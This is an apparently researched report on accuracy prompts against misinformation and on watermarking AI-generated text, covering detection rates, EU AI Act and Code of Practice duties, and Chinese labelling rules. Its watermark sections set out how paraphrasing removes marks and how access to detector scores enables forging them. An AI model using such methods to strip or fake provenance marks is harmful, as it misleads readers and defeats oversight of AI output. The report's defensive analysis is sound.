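The reminder had its largest effect on the headlines that seemed least plausible. It didn't lead people to rate accuracy as more important, which fits the idea that it redirects their attention without changing their values. It may not improve their judgement either. In *Trust issues*, an accuracy prompt didn't change which online sources adolescents trusted, though the older ones became less likely to share inaccurate websites and more likely to share accurate ones.

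To estimate how much each explanation contributes, Pennycook and colleagues asked some of their 710 participants to judge the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it. They compared this group with participants who made no such judgements, and attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to people's willingness to share headlines they know are false. The 51% figure may be too high, because people who have just called a headline false may not want to admit that they would share it.

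The man in the garlic example believes the claim, so a reminder to consider accuracy would probably leave him as confident as before. It might have more effect on his sister if she forwards the message without much thought.

### An independent test

In 2022 the same research group pooled 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that it had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Intentions to share false headlines fell by about 10%, from 34.1 to 30.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, while intentions to share true ones barely changed, from 39.6 to 40.4. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports the same change as a 72% improvement in discernment, the gap between intentions to share true and false headlines. This percentage is much larger because the gap was small to begin with.

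The team included every relevant study it had run, whether or not the prompt had worked, so the average can't have been inflated by leaving out failures. But all 20 experiments came from this one team and used similar methods.

In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2021) independently repeated an experiment from *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*. The Pennycook group ran the original in March 2020 with 856 people, using 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic. Discernment in that experiment was 2.8 times as high with the reminder as without it.

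The replication found no effect among its first 701 participants. Under rules set in advance, the researchers then recruited 882 more. In the combined sample, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the reminder as without it, and the effect was about half the size of the original. The researchers didn't adjust this result for having tested the data twice, so it looks a little more certain than it is.

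People in the replication's control group were already better at favouring true headlines than those in the original, perhaps because they had learned more about COVID-19 misinformation as the pandemic went on. This may have left less room for the reminder to help. In the original, the improvement came from people becoming more willing to share true headlines. In the replication, as in most of the later experiments, it came from people becoming less willing to share false ones. Only this second change would slow the spread of something like the garlic message.

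Roozenbeek and van der Linden also suspected that the effect wears off after a few headlines, since similar psychological effects can fade within seconds. Their test for a steady decline fell just short of statistical significance. In eight of the pooled experiments, with 10,236 people, the reminder improved discernment by 6.5 points over the first four headlines and by 4.5 points over the rest. So the effect may weaken early on, but it seems to last through 20 or 30 headlines. The experiments covered only a single sitting and didn't measure whether the effect lasts until the next day.

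### Does it work for Republicans?

In the replication, the reminder significantly improved discernment among Democrats but not among Republicans, though the difference between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. Pennycook and colleagues' earlier experiments found an improvement for both parties, about twice as large for Democrats.

The disagreement led to an adversarial collaboration, a study that researchers with opposing views design and run together. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, Martel, Rathje and colleagues from both teams, including Pennycook and van der Linden, pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. They analysed the data in 70 ways so that neither side could pick the method that suited it. Accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 analyses. However, the size of the effect depended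 on party when the prompt consisted of judging a single headline, the kind of prompt used in the replication.

The reminder works for both parties, but its most common form probably works less well for Republicans. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* attributes this difference to volunteers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, because the difference didn't appear reliably in more representative samples.

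### From surveys to real feeds

In all of these experiments, people only said what they would share. Pennycook and colleagues also tried the reminder on Twitter, with 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Accounts run by the researchers sent each user a private message asking how accurate one non-political headline was. The researchers chose the date of each message at random, then compared what users shared in the 24 hours after receiving it with what was shared by users who hadn't yet received one.

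The researchers scored each news site from 0 to 1, using fact-checkers' ratings. Infowars scored 0.02, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. Before the message, the links that these users shared averaged 0.34. On days when users posted, the message raised that average by 4.8%, to about 0.36. The improvement was small, but many users may not have read the message, which would make the estimate too low.

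The message improved only retweets without a comment, which made up 72% of the posts, and had no such effect when users had written something themselves. The inattention theory predicts this, since writing takes more thought than tapping a button. The result also suggests that reminders may work less well inside an AI assistant, where people often work on the text before sending it.

*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two far larger trials, which delivered the reminder as advertising. Staff at Meta ran the first on 33,043,471 Facebook users in the United States in early 2023. Over three weeks, people in the treatment group saw an accuracy prompt in place of an ordinary advert about three times on average. Some saw tips for thinking critically, and others saw a nine-second video, a poll question, or the message that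 88% of Americans think the accuracy of news matters.

The researchers then checked whether each user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first advert. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or Facebook's software had flagged it. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, 2.6% fewer shared any in that hour than in the control group. The adverts had no effect on the other 93.5% of users, who had no recent misinformation sharing to reduce. Sharing of other posts didn't change significantly, so platforms should find the adverts easier to accept than Twitter's quote box.

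The 2.6% is a relative change. Few people share misinformation in any given hour, so the absolute difference was less than one person in every thousand recent sharers. Over the full three weeks, the researchers detected no effect. With a reproduction number of 0.9, a 2.6% cut at every hop would shrink the average cascade from 10 sharers to about 8, but only if the effect lasted.

The Twitter trial tested whether more frequent reminders would have a longer effect. In three experiments with 75,763 users, an academic team ran the reminders as adverts aimed at active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. Users reached by the campaign saw about three reminders a day for 8 to 22 days, drawn from 50 different videos so that people wouldn't get used to them. The treatment group shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. Only about 60% of the treatment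 group saw an advert, and the researchers estimate that the reduction among those users was 6.3%. The effect didn't fade during the campaign.

In two of the three experiments, "low-quality content" meant links to news sites with poor ratings. In the third, run during the 2022 truckers' protest in Canada, it meant hashtags such as #freedomconvoy. That hashtag expresses a political position rather than a false claim, so using it less isn't quite the same as sharing less misinformation. The researchers found similar results when they counted links in all three experiments.

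A fourth Twitter experiment found no effect among 81,290 less active users who had shared links to low-quality sites in earlier months but not recently. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, the overall reduction was less than 1% and was not statistically significant. They argue that reminders should target people who are currently sharing misinformation, which agrees with the Facebook result. But encrypted apps such as WhatsApp can't do this because they can't identify those people. A platform that showed reminders to everyone should expect a reduction closer to the pooled figure.

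### Why the effect shrinks

Lin and Pennycook give several reasons why adverts would achieve less than the 10% found in surveys. In a survey everyone sees the reminder, but on a platform many people scroll past it. Survey researchers know which headlines are false, whereas the field trials relied on software and on ratings of whole websites, and mistakes in classifying posts can hide part of the effect. Also, when someone in a trial's treatment group decides not to share a false post, fewer people in the control group see it and pass it on, which narrows the difference between the groups. A reminder that someone actually reads may therefore have a larger effect than the trials measured.

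Other reasons are less encouraging. Most surveys use blatantly false headlines, which people reject easily once they stop to think. Much real misinformation is more plausible, and the people who share it may sincerely believe it. Survey participants may also misjudge what they would do, as Guriev and colleagues' experiment suggested. In a survey, the headlines appear seconds after the reminder, while on a feed an hour may pass between them.

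The reminders did about as well as adverts usually do. Across more than 600 advertising experiments on Facebook, the median increase in purchases and similar outcomes was 5%. Lin told Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, that prompts reaching more people over longer periods could have a much greater effect. The paper suggests pop-ups, which are harder to ignore but might be more annoying. People may also get used to them, as they did to Facebook's COVID-19 box. Martel doubts that platforms will pay for such work, telling Glauser that there seems to be no corporate will to invest heavily in content moderation.

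Nobody knows how well reminders work on the small group that shares most fake news. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* points out that its surveys may not have included any of them. In the Twitter trials, the effect didn't differ significantly between heavier and lighter sharers, though the estimated effect was weaker for heavier sharers.

### A reminder from a chatbot

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, but the survey effect seems to carry over to other countries. Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, ran an experiment on COVID-19 claims with 34,286 people. An accuracy prompt reduced intentions to share false claims by 9.4%.

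Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2024) used a chatbot to give the reminder in *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria*. They recruited 15,292 people through Facebook adverts, and the bot questioned them in Messenger, an app they already used. It showed each person two true and two false posts about preventing or treating COVID-19 and asked whether they would share them, publicly on their timeline or privately through Messenger. Some people then received a reminder or another kind of help, and everyone saw four more posts.

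The researchers first tried 40 combinations of measures on 4,761 people, using an algorithm that assigned more and more participants to the combinations that seemed to be working. They then tested the most promising ones on 10,531 new participants. The accuracy reminder lowered the rate at which people wanted to share false posts from 46.6% to 44.3%, a relative fall of 4.9%, and had no clear effect on true posts.

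Offer-Westort and colleagues used their own version of discernment, half the number of true posts shared minus the number of false ones, because they reason that sharing a falsehood does more harm than sharing a fact does good. This weighting can change which intervention looks best. In the example where people share 40 true and 34 false headlines, a plain pause worsens ordinary discernment but improves the weighted score from −14 to −11.

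People were more willing to send false posts privately than to publish them (41.9% versus 38.7%). The reminder reduced public sharing by 2.5 percentage points and private sharing by 1.8, though the private reduction was not quite statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about their reputation in public. If so, it would be hard for a reminder to work in a family chat, where the garlic message spreads.

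Advice worked better than a reminder for about a fifth of the participants. These people wanted to share 49.0% of false posts after seeing Facebook's tips for spotting false news, compared with 55.5% after the reminder. The researchers had used the first stage to predict who these people would be, and the group tended to have lower digital literacy. This makes sense if a reminder helps only those who can already tell true from false. The researchers estimated that giving each person whichever of the two measures suited them would reduce false sharing by 7%.

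The chatbot study also found that fact-checkers' labels on the false posts did not measurably change sharing. By contrast, Glauser describes a US study led by Martel, with over 14,000 participants, in which such labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25%. The two studies differ in country, posts and method, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

Reminders and labels may work better together. Chan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-national examination of the effects of accuracy nudges*, tested both in the United Kingdom, the United States and Hong Kong. Neither directly affected what people were willing to share. But when people who had received the reminder saw a false post labelled "False", they judged it less accurate and were less willing to share it. Perhaps the reminder makes people more likely to act on a label they would otherwise overlook.

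*Combating misinformation* compared nine measures, including accuracy reminders, literacy tips and corrections, in one experiment with 33,233 Americans. Many improved discernment, though they work in different ways, so a platform or an AI company has several reasonable options.

An AI assistant could go further than a reminder by discussing the claim itself. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a study that followed 67 people for a month. They were 21% better at detecting misinformation with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week their performance without it had fallen by 15.3%. The study was small and didn't measure sharing. If the pattern holds, people may need help when they decide whether to share. The assistant that worded the garlic message won't be involved when the man's sister forwards it.

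## Can a piece of text carry a lasting mark that an AI wrote it?

When the man's sister forwards the garlic message, her friend can learn that an AI worded it only if something sent with the message shows this. Image files can hold such a record. When Claude produces an image in a supported format, it attaches a Content Credential, which Anthropic describes as a small, cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata (information stored alongside the visible content). The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing programs also use. Any C2PA-aware program can read it, and a forger can't produce a valid signature without the signer's secret key.

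Such notes are easy to lose. OpenAI says that uploads and downloads can remove them, and that resizing a picture, changing its format or taking a screenshot can break them. The company therefore also adds an invisible watermark to the images themselves. It still warns users of its checking tool that an image with neither signal may have come from its models.

Plain text has no place for a note. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that C2PA doesn't apply to plain text. The man could send a signed PDF instead of pasting his message, but the signature would be lost as soon as his sister copied the words out of it. A text watermark would survive the copying because it is in the words themselves.

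### How a secret key leaves a pattern

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, it gives every possible choice a probability, and the software draws one at random, like rolling a weighted die. A watermark changes the source of that randomness.

Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on its textGrain watermark, explained this with an example in a Chinese newspaper interview by 樊 (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model has written "The weather today is very" and is equally likely to continue with "warm" or "cold". The software puts a secret key and the last few words into a function whose output is always the same for the same input but looks random to anyone without the key. Depending on the output, the chance of "warm" becomes either 70% or 30%. Half of all possible keys favour "warm" and half favour "cold", so on average over the keys each word still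 has a 50% chance.

A company doesn't use every possible key, but even a single key favours "warm" in one sentence and "cold" in another, because the function also depends on the preceding words, which vary throughout a text. Someone who read thousands of replies wouldn't see the weather described as warm more often than in replies without the mark.

A watermark is distortion-free, as *TTMark* (2026) uses the term, if the word probabilities averaged over the secret key are identical to the model's own. A design from 2023 doesn't have this property because it uses the key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step and then makes every green word more likely.

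A model without a watermark already draws at random among words it rates as acceptable, and a distortion-free watermark replaces that random draw with another. This counters a common criticism, reported by the law firm ArentFox Schiff in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, that watermarks make a model less precise in choosing the word that fits best. According to Anthropic, Google DeepMind tested its watermark on part of its Gemini assistant's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in how often users rated replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

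### How a detector adds up small tilts

A detector needs only the text and the key. At each word, it uses the preceding words to recalculate which way the key would have tilted the choice, then checks whether the actual word matches. Human-written text matches about half the time by chance, while the watermarked text in the example matches about 70% of the time.

One word choice that agrees with the watermark key is very weak evidence of a watermark, but many together can be strong evidence. Suppose a text contains 100 places where the model had an even choice between two words. Unmarked text agrees with the key at about 50 of them on average, and watermarked text at about 70. A detector that reports a watermark at 63 or more agreements would then flag less than 1% of unmarked texts and about 95% of watermarked ones.

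Detection quickly gets harder as texts get shorter. With 25 such places, the detector needs 19 agreements to keep the false positive rate below 1%, and only about 34% of marked texts have that many. With ten places, all ten must agree, and the detector finds only about 3% of marked texts.

These numbers count open choices, and many words in a text aren't open choices. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia", and only "Mathematica" can come next. The watermark can't affect the next word there, or after "2 + 2 =". In the garlic message, "pressure" is nearly certain after "high blood", while the greeting and most of the adjectives could easily have been different. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) explain in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* that computer code is hard to mark for the same reason.

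A model's settings also affect watermarking. Developers often restrict a model to its more likely words to improve its output, which leaves fewer choices that can carry a watermark. *TTMark* tries to recover some of them by treating two consecutive tokens as one choice, since a pair can vary even when each token barely does. Anthropic warns that text from some of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the default settings for how randomly the model picks words.

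### SynthID Text, textGrain and Keyrings

A stronger tilt is easier to detect, but it makes the choice of words less random. The three watermarks that AI companies have described in most detail handle this trade-off differently.

SynthID Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic adapted for Claude, chooses words by tournament. In each round, the software draws two candidates from the model's own probabilities and keeps the one that scores higher under the key. Suppose "warm" and "cold" are equally likely and "warm" scores higher. "Cold" wins only when both candidates are "cold", which happens a quarter of the time, so one round raises the chance of "warm" from 50% to 75%. Further rounds use new scores and strengthen the signal. Milis and colleagues used 30 rounds in their tests.

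OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits how much randomness the mark may use up. Engineers measure randomness as entropy. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the tilt in the weather example uses about 0.12 bits, or 12% of what was available. OpenAI sets a maximum share, called the entropy budget. The software sorts the vocabulary into groups, scores the groups with the key, and shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones as far as the budget allows. Words in the same group keep their original odds relative to each other. Li told 樊 that some earlier watermarks also preserved randomness, but that their strength settings didn't directly show how much they used.

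The French company Mistral took the opposite approach in December 2026, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. Its watermark, Keyrings, lets the key settle each choice outright, using a method called Gumbel-max. Every candidate word gets a number r between 0 and 1, computed from the key and the preceding words, and the software picks the word for which

r^(1/p)

is largest, where p is the model's probability for that word. With "warm" and "cold" at 50% each, the word with the larger r wins. Likelier words have an advantage, and over many draws each word wins exactly as often as the model intended.

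The standard detector for Gumbel-max looks up r for each word and adds up the values of −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, each word contributes 1 on average. In marked text, a word chosen from two equally likely options contributes 1.5 on average, because the software picked the larger of two numbers. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1 still contributes 1 on average, so it provides no evidence of the mark.

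The weakness of Gumbel-max is that asking the same question twice with the same key produces the same answer. Keyrings therefore picks one of several sets of keys at random for each request, so that repeated questions can get different answers. It can also mix in some private randomness, which slightly weakens detection.

Mistral also built a new detector, TextOrca, which gives some tokens more weight than others. In text marked with Meta's TextSeal watermark, it found more marks than TextSeal's official detector. A company that keeps its keys could therefore use a better detector later to identify more of its old text.

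textGrain's restraint makes it harder to detect. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, proved this for long texts that people have heavily edited. They describe a text of n tokens in which a proportion of about n^(−p) still carries the watermark and the model's uncertainty about each token is about n^(−q). For large n, a basic version of textGrain is detectable if p + q < 1/2, and Gumbel-max if 2p + q < 1. The conditions are the same if the model has plenty of choice (q = 0), but differ if it has little. Take 10,000 tokens and q = 0.4, which makes the uncertainty about 2.5%. textGrain then needs roughly 40% of the tokens to survive editing, and Gumbel-max only about 6%. These figures ignore constant factors, so they show the direction of the difference and not real thresholds.

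Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a simple watermark that uses the same amount of entropy as textGrain but remains detectable in cases where textGrain isn't. A later version of textGrain could therefore be easier to detect without using more entropy.

### How often detectors find the mark

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports the textGrain figures by length, and 樊 reports the effect of replacing words with synonyms. These results come from the companies' own tests.

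| Watermark and text | Length in tokens | False positive target | Marks found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| textGrain, psychology | 200 | 1% | about 80% |
| textGrain, psychology | 400 | 1% | about 95% |
| textGrain, before editing | 400 | 1% | 92% |
| textGrain, 10% of words replaced | 400 | 1% | 66% |
| textGrain, 25% of words replaced | 400 | 1% | 17% |
| Keyrings with TextOrca | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% |

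The garlic message has about 200 tokens. If its wording is as free as that of a psychology text, a detector like OpenAI's would miss it about one time in five. OpenAI found "substantially lower" detection rates for mathematics.

The ranking of these watermarks will remain uncertain until someone without a competing product compares them. Mistral's result looks better, since Keyrings reached 91% to 95% with a false positive target ten times stricter. Mistral also reports that Keyrings beat comparable versions of textGrain and SynthID Text in a direct test, at an equal loss of variety, but Mistral chose the texts, the models and the settings for the rival watermarks. OpenAI's own comparisons found that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods OpenAI tried, including SynthID Text.

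Editing does a lot of damage to the mark because each token's score also depends on the tokens before it. If the function uses the three previous tokens, as in the tests by Milis and colleagues, replacing one token spoils its own score and those of the next three. Replacing a tenth of the tokens at random leaves about 66% of the scores intact (0.9⁴), and replacing a quarter leaves about 32% (0.75⁴). Texts that only just reached the detector's threshold before editing then fall below it.

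Some watermarks tolerate editing much better than textGrain did in OpenAI's test. Milis and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in Gumbel-max-watermarked texts of about 360 tokens and still detected the watermark in 93% to 98% of them, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The texts and models differ too much for an exact comparison with textGrain, but Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee would predict a gap in this direction.

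Rewriting the whole text does far more damage to any watermark. When Milis and colleagues had another model paraphrase marked texts, the watermark could no longer be detected in 70% to 95% of them. Translation also replaces every word, so it removes the original mark. If Claude does the translation, though, the new text has Claude's watermark. So if a relative used Claude to translate the neighbour's handwritten tip into Portuguese, the message would be marked even though no AI had made up or polished the claim.

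*Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. They suit the garlic message better than the editing figures suggest, because people rarely rewrite a message they forward. If the mark is still there after the man's own changes, it is just as strong after 50 forwards as after one. Someone who wants to hide AI use can paraphrase the text or use a model without a watermark. Openly downloadable models make the second option easy, since whoever runs the model also controls the software that picks the words.

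### What a flag is worth

When a detector reports a mark, the chance that it is right depends partly on the share of texts that carry the mark, so a 1% false positive rate does not mean that 99% of its reports are correct.

Take 1,000 posts of about 200 tokens, of which 100 carry the watermark. With 80% detection, the detector flags 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the 900 unmarked posts, which is nine. So 80 of the 89 flags are right, or about 90%. Now suppose only ten of the 1,000 posts carry the watermark. The detector flags eight of those and about ten of the 990 unmarked ones, so only about 45% of its flags are right. In general,

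share of flags that are right = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of posts that carry the mark, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate.

On LinkedIn, where Pangram's software classed 41% of long posts as AI-written, a flag would usually be right. In family chats full of short messages that people typed themselves, marked text is probably much rarer, so half of the flags or more could be wrong, with consequences for people who wrote their own words.

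Lowering the false positive rate makes flags much more reliable. With Mistral's lower figure of 91% detection at 0.1% false positives, about 90% of flags would be right even if only one post in a hundred carried the mark. But detectors then miss more short texts, because they require stronger evidence.

Checking for several companies' marks raises the false positive rate. Each company has its own key, so a platform has to run five tests to recognise text from five companies' assistants. If each test has a 1% false positive rate and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of unmarked posts will trigger at least one of them. With one post in ten marked, the share of correct flags would fall from 90% to about 64%.

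If a detector wrongly flags a council's flood warning as AI-written, it will also flag every forwarded copy, because the words are the same. Testing more copies therefore provides no new evidence.

### Counting hops, carrying data and keeping logs

A watermark can't show how many times a message has been forwarded, because forwarding leaves the words unchanged. Recording each forward would mean rewriting part of the text, which readers wouldn't accept in a message from a relative. A public platform can count identical copies without a watermark by comparing posts.

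The watermarks described so far show only whether the mark is present. Multi-bit watermarks, which are still experimental, also hold data such as a timestamp or a user identifier. Each part of the data determines which way some of the word choices tilt. *StealthInk* (2025) argues that such watermarks are needed because detecting AI text isn't enough to prevent misuse, and investigators need to trace it.

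Short messages have little room for such data. In the weather example, each choice carries at most about 0.12 bits, so 100 choices carry at most about 12 bits. In theory, that is just enough to distinguish about 4,000 accounts, but an assistant may have hundreds of millions. Practical codes carry less. If a watermark used ten choices for each bit of a ten-bit number and the detector took the majority for each bit, it would detect the mark 95% of the time but read the whole number correctly only about 35% of the time.

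In *QuantileMark*, Zhu, Huang and Wan (2026) describe a multi-bit code in which the evidence for every encoded message is about equally strong. They report better recovery than earlier methods with negligible effect on quality. A multi-bit mark could work well for long documents, but the large companies have so far avoided the privacy risk. Anthropic's mark contains nothing about the user or the conversation, and OpenAI's detector doesn't identify the user.

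A company could log everything its assistant writes and search the log for matches, instead of marking the text. A paper cited in *CertMark* (2026) argues for this in its title, *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. A search can compare meanings as well as words, so it can recognise a paraphrase that no longer contains a watermark. It also works for factual text, where a watermark is weak.

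Searching a log can produce false matches, though. Thousands of people may ask for a friendly message about garlic and blood pressure, and the replies will resemble each other and messages that people wrote themselves. The larger the log, the more likely it is to contain something similar to any given text, and short messages are harder to tell apart. The company would also have to keep private conversations, perhaps including ones that users had deleted, and anyone allowed to search the log could learn what others had asked about. Like a watermark, a log covers only the company's own assistant. It could show when the message began but not how many people have passed it on since.

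### Could everyone have a detector?

A mark doesn't help a reader if only the AI company can check for it. ArentFox Schiff points out that nobody can independently confirm a company's result. A European Commission (2026) study of text marking lists among its criteria that people should be able to verify a mark and interpret the result easily, and that one detection method should work across companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict access to their detectors. According to Rijo, OpenAI cites the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

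The usual technical objection to a public detector is that attackers could keep changing a text and checking the result. Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, measured how much this would help attackers. They tried to remove the watermark from an open model's answers to 1,000 everyday questions, and to forge it in human answers to similar questions. Forgery may be the greater danger for public information, because someone who could add Claude's mark to the council's flood warning could present the result as proof that the warning was fake.

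The table shows how often the attacks succeeded when a model rewrote the whole text, across four versions of two watermarks.

| What attackers could see | Marks removed | Marks forged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | 70–95% | 0–0.4% |
| A yes or no answer | 81–99% | 0.3–1.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 6–79% |

Publishing every token's score would clearly be a mistake, and publishing only the overall score is about as bad, because an attacker can change one word and work out its score from how the total changes. A plain yes or no answer is much safer. It makes removing the mark somewhat easier, since attackers can stop as soon as the answer changes, but removal was already easy, and forging the mark remains almost impossible. A company could also limit how many texts each person may check.

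Milis and colleagues propose splitting the key so that anyone can test for half of the mark. For each token the model writes, the software randomly uses either a public key or a private one. In genuine text, the public and private halves of the mark are about equally strong. Attackers who adjust a text to fool the public detector change mainly the public half, and the company, which has both keys, can detect the imbalance.

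This catches most careless forgeries, but fewer careful ones. Attackers who could see every token's public score and tried to keep the imbalance small got forged text past both of the company's tests 45% of the time when they replaced individual words. They succeeded at most 6% of the time when they rewrote the whole text. Milis and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited, and that detection could therefore be public. Their figures support this well for a yes-or-no service but less well for publishing the key itself, at least if people would treat a positive result as proof.

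Cryptographers have tried to do better by embedding a digital signature in the text that anyone could verify and nobody could forge. Existing methods either lose the signature unless an unbroken stretch of the text survives, or are impractical for predictable text. Milis and colleagues know of no method that is robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

An encrypted app like WhatsApp would gain the most from a public key. The recipient's phone already reads the forwarding count after decrypting a message, and it could check the text for a watermark in the same way, without sending it to an AI company. But people can extract a key from an app on their own phone, so putting the key in the app would effectively publish the score of every token. That would be defensible only if the key were split. The phone could then test for only half of the signal, and it would often find nothing in a message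 as short as the garlic one.

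## What must AI companies mark under the law, and what do they mark now?

Anthropic and OpenAI began watermarking text in 2026. Anthropic says it marks Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI presented its watermark as a response to the same Act. Article 50 of the Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, places one duty on the companies that make AI systems and a different one on the organisations that publish what those systems write.

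### The two duties in Article 50

The first duty falls on providers, the companies that develop an AI system and put it on the market. Article 50(2) requires them to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that a machine can detect their origin. The European Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable (able to work across companies), robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. It doesn't have to be visible to readers. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use the output inside it (Garina, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, 2026).

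The second duty falls on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. Under Article 50(4), they must visibly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Under this law, only images, recordings and videos can be deepfakes.

Both duties have exemptions. Providers don't have to mark the output of tools that only do standard editing or don't substantially change what the user put in. Garina reports that the Commission's draft guidelines put spellchecking, grammar correction and format conversion in this group. Deployers don't have to label text if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Art, satire and fiction have lighter rules, and police uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt.

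For the garlic message, only the AI company has a duty. The man isn't a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. WhatsApp isn't one either, since the draft guidelines generally exclude services that only host or transmit other people's content. The guidelines encourage people who receive AI content to preserve its marks, but the sister would break no rule by forwarding the message without one. A health website that published the same text straight from an assistant would have to label it, unless an editor had read it first and taken responsibility for it. This exception would apply even if the editor had missed that the claim was false.

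In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (2026), Stan points out that the marking and labelling duties fit together oddly. Claude's watermark can appear in a person's own writing that Claude has only proofread, though the Act exempts proofreading, while a newspaper can publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because a light proofread often leaves too little of the watermark to detect, but it has more force when someone asks Claude to smooth out a whole letter.

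Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. Ball, in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026), traces the extension to an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and estimates that it covered most chatbots people had used that summer. The extension didn't apply to deployers, who have had to label their publications since August 2026. A company that breaks either rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

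### What the Code of Practice adds for text

Article 50 doesn't specify how to mark content, but companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. The Code is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is adequate, so companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign have to persuade the authorities in each country that their own methods are good enough. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July.

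For most content, the Code requires two layers of marking because no single technique yet has all four qualities named in the Act. The first is digitally signed metadata, such as a Content Credential. The second is an invisible watermark, which may survive if someone removes the metadata. Companies may also log what the system produced or fingerprint each output, storing a compact description of it so that they can recognise copies later, but neither method can replace the two required layers. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ notes that fingerprinting suits sound and pictures better than text.

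Plain text can't hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone for it. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the Code requires companies to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but they needn't mark "very short text" below that. The garlic message is about 200 tokens long, and most of what people send to family chats is shorter. The threshold makes technical sense, since detectors miss many short texts, but it means the Code doesn't require a mark on the text that people forward most easily.

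Companies that sign must also keep existing metadata when someone feeds marked content into their systems, ban users from deliberately removing marks, and not sell tools designed to remove them. The metadata rule does little for text. If the man pastes Claude's draft into another company's assistant and asks for a livelier version, the second assistant has no metadata to keep, and its rewrite carries at most its own mark.

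The Code also requires each company to offer a detector for its marks, in principle free of charge, with guaranteed access for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable. The man's relatives therefore have no right to check the message themselves.

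Even an expert has to know which company's detector to use. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem* (2026), Hof imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, each marking its text with a different key. Someone who found a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. If each detector independently had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked text, at least one of the hundred would flag about 63% of unmarked texts, compared with 4.9% if there were five detectors.

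The Code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection interoperable. According to Freshfields, they can adopt a standard interface that sends each query to the right detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, run a shared detector together, or propose an equally effective alternative. With a shared detector, people would not have to search for the right one. But if it ran every company's test, the false alarms would still add up unless it required stronger evidence to report a watermark.

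A signpost avoids that problem but takes up room in the text. Distinguishing a hundred companies takes seven bits. If each bit used ten open word choices, with the 70/30 tilt from the earlier weather example, the signpost would use 70 choices, and a detector would read all seven bits correctly only about half the time. A signpost would work much better in a long report than in the garlic message.

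### China, California and other laws

China has required labels since 1 September 2025, under its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content. For text, its rules go further than the EU's in three ways. Services that generate human-like text must add a visible notice in the text or next to it on the screen. If users can download, copy or export the content, the file must include the label. Users can ask for a version without the visible label, but the company must first explain that they are then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

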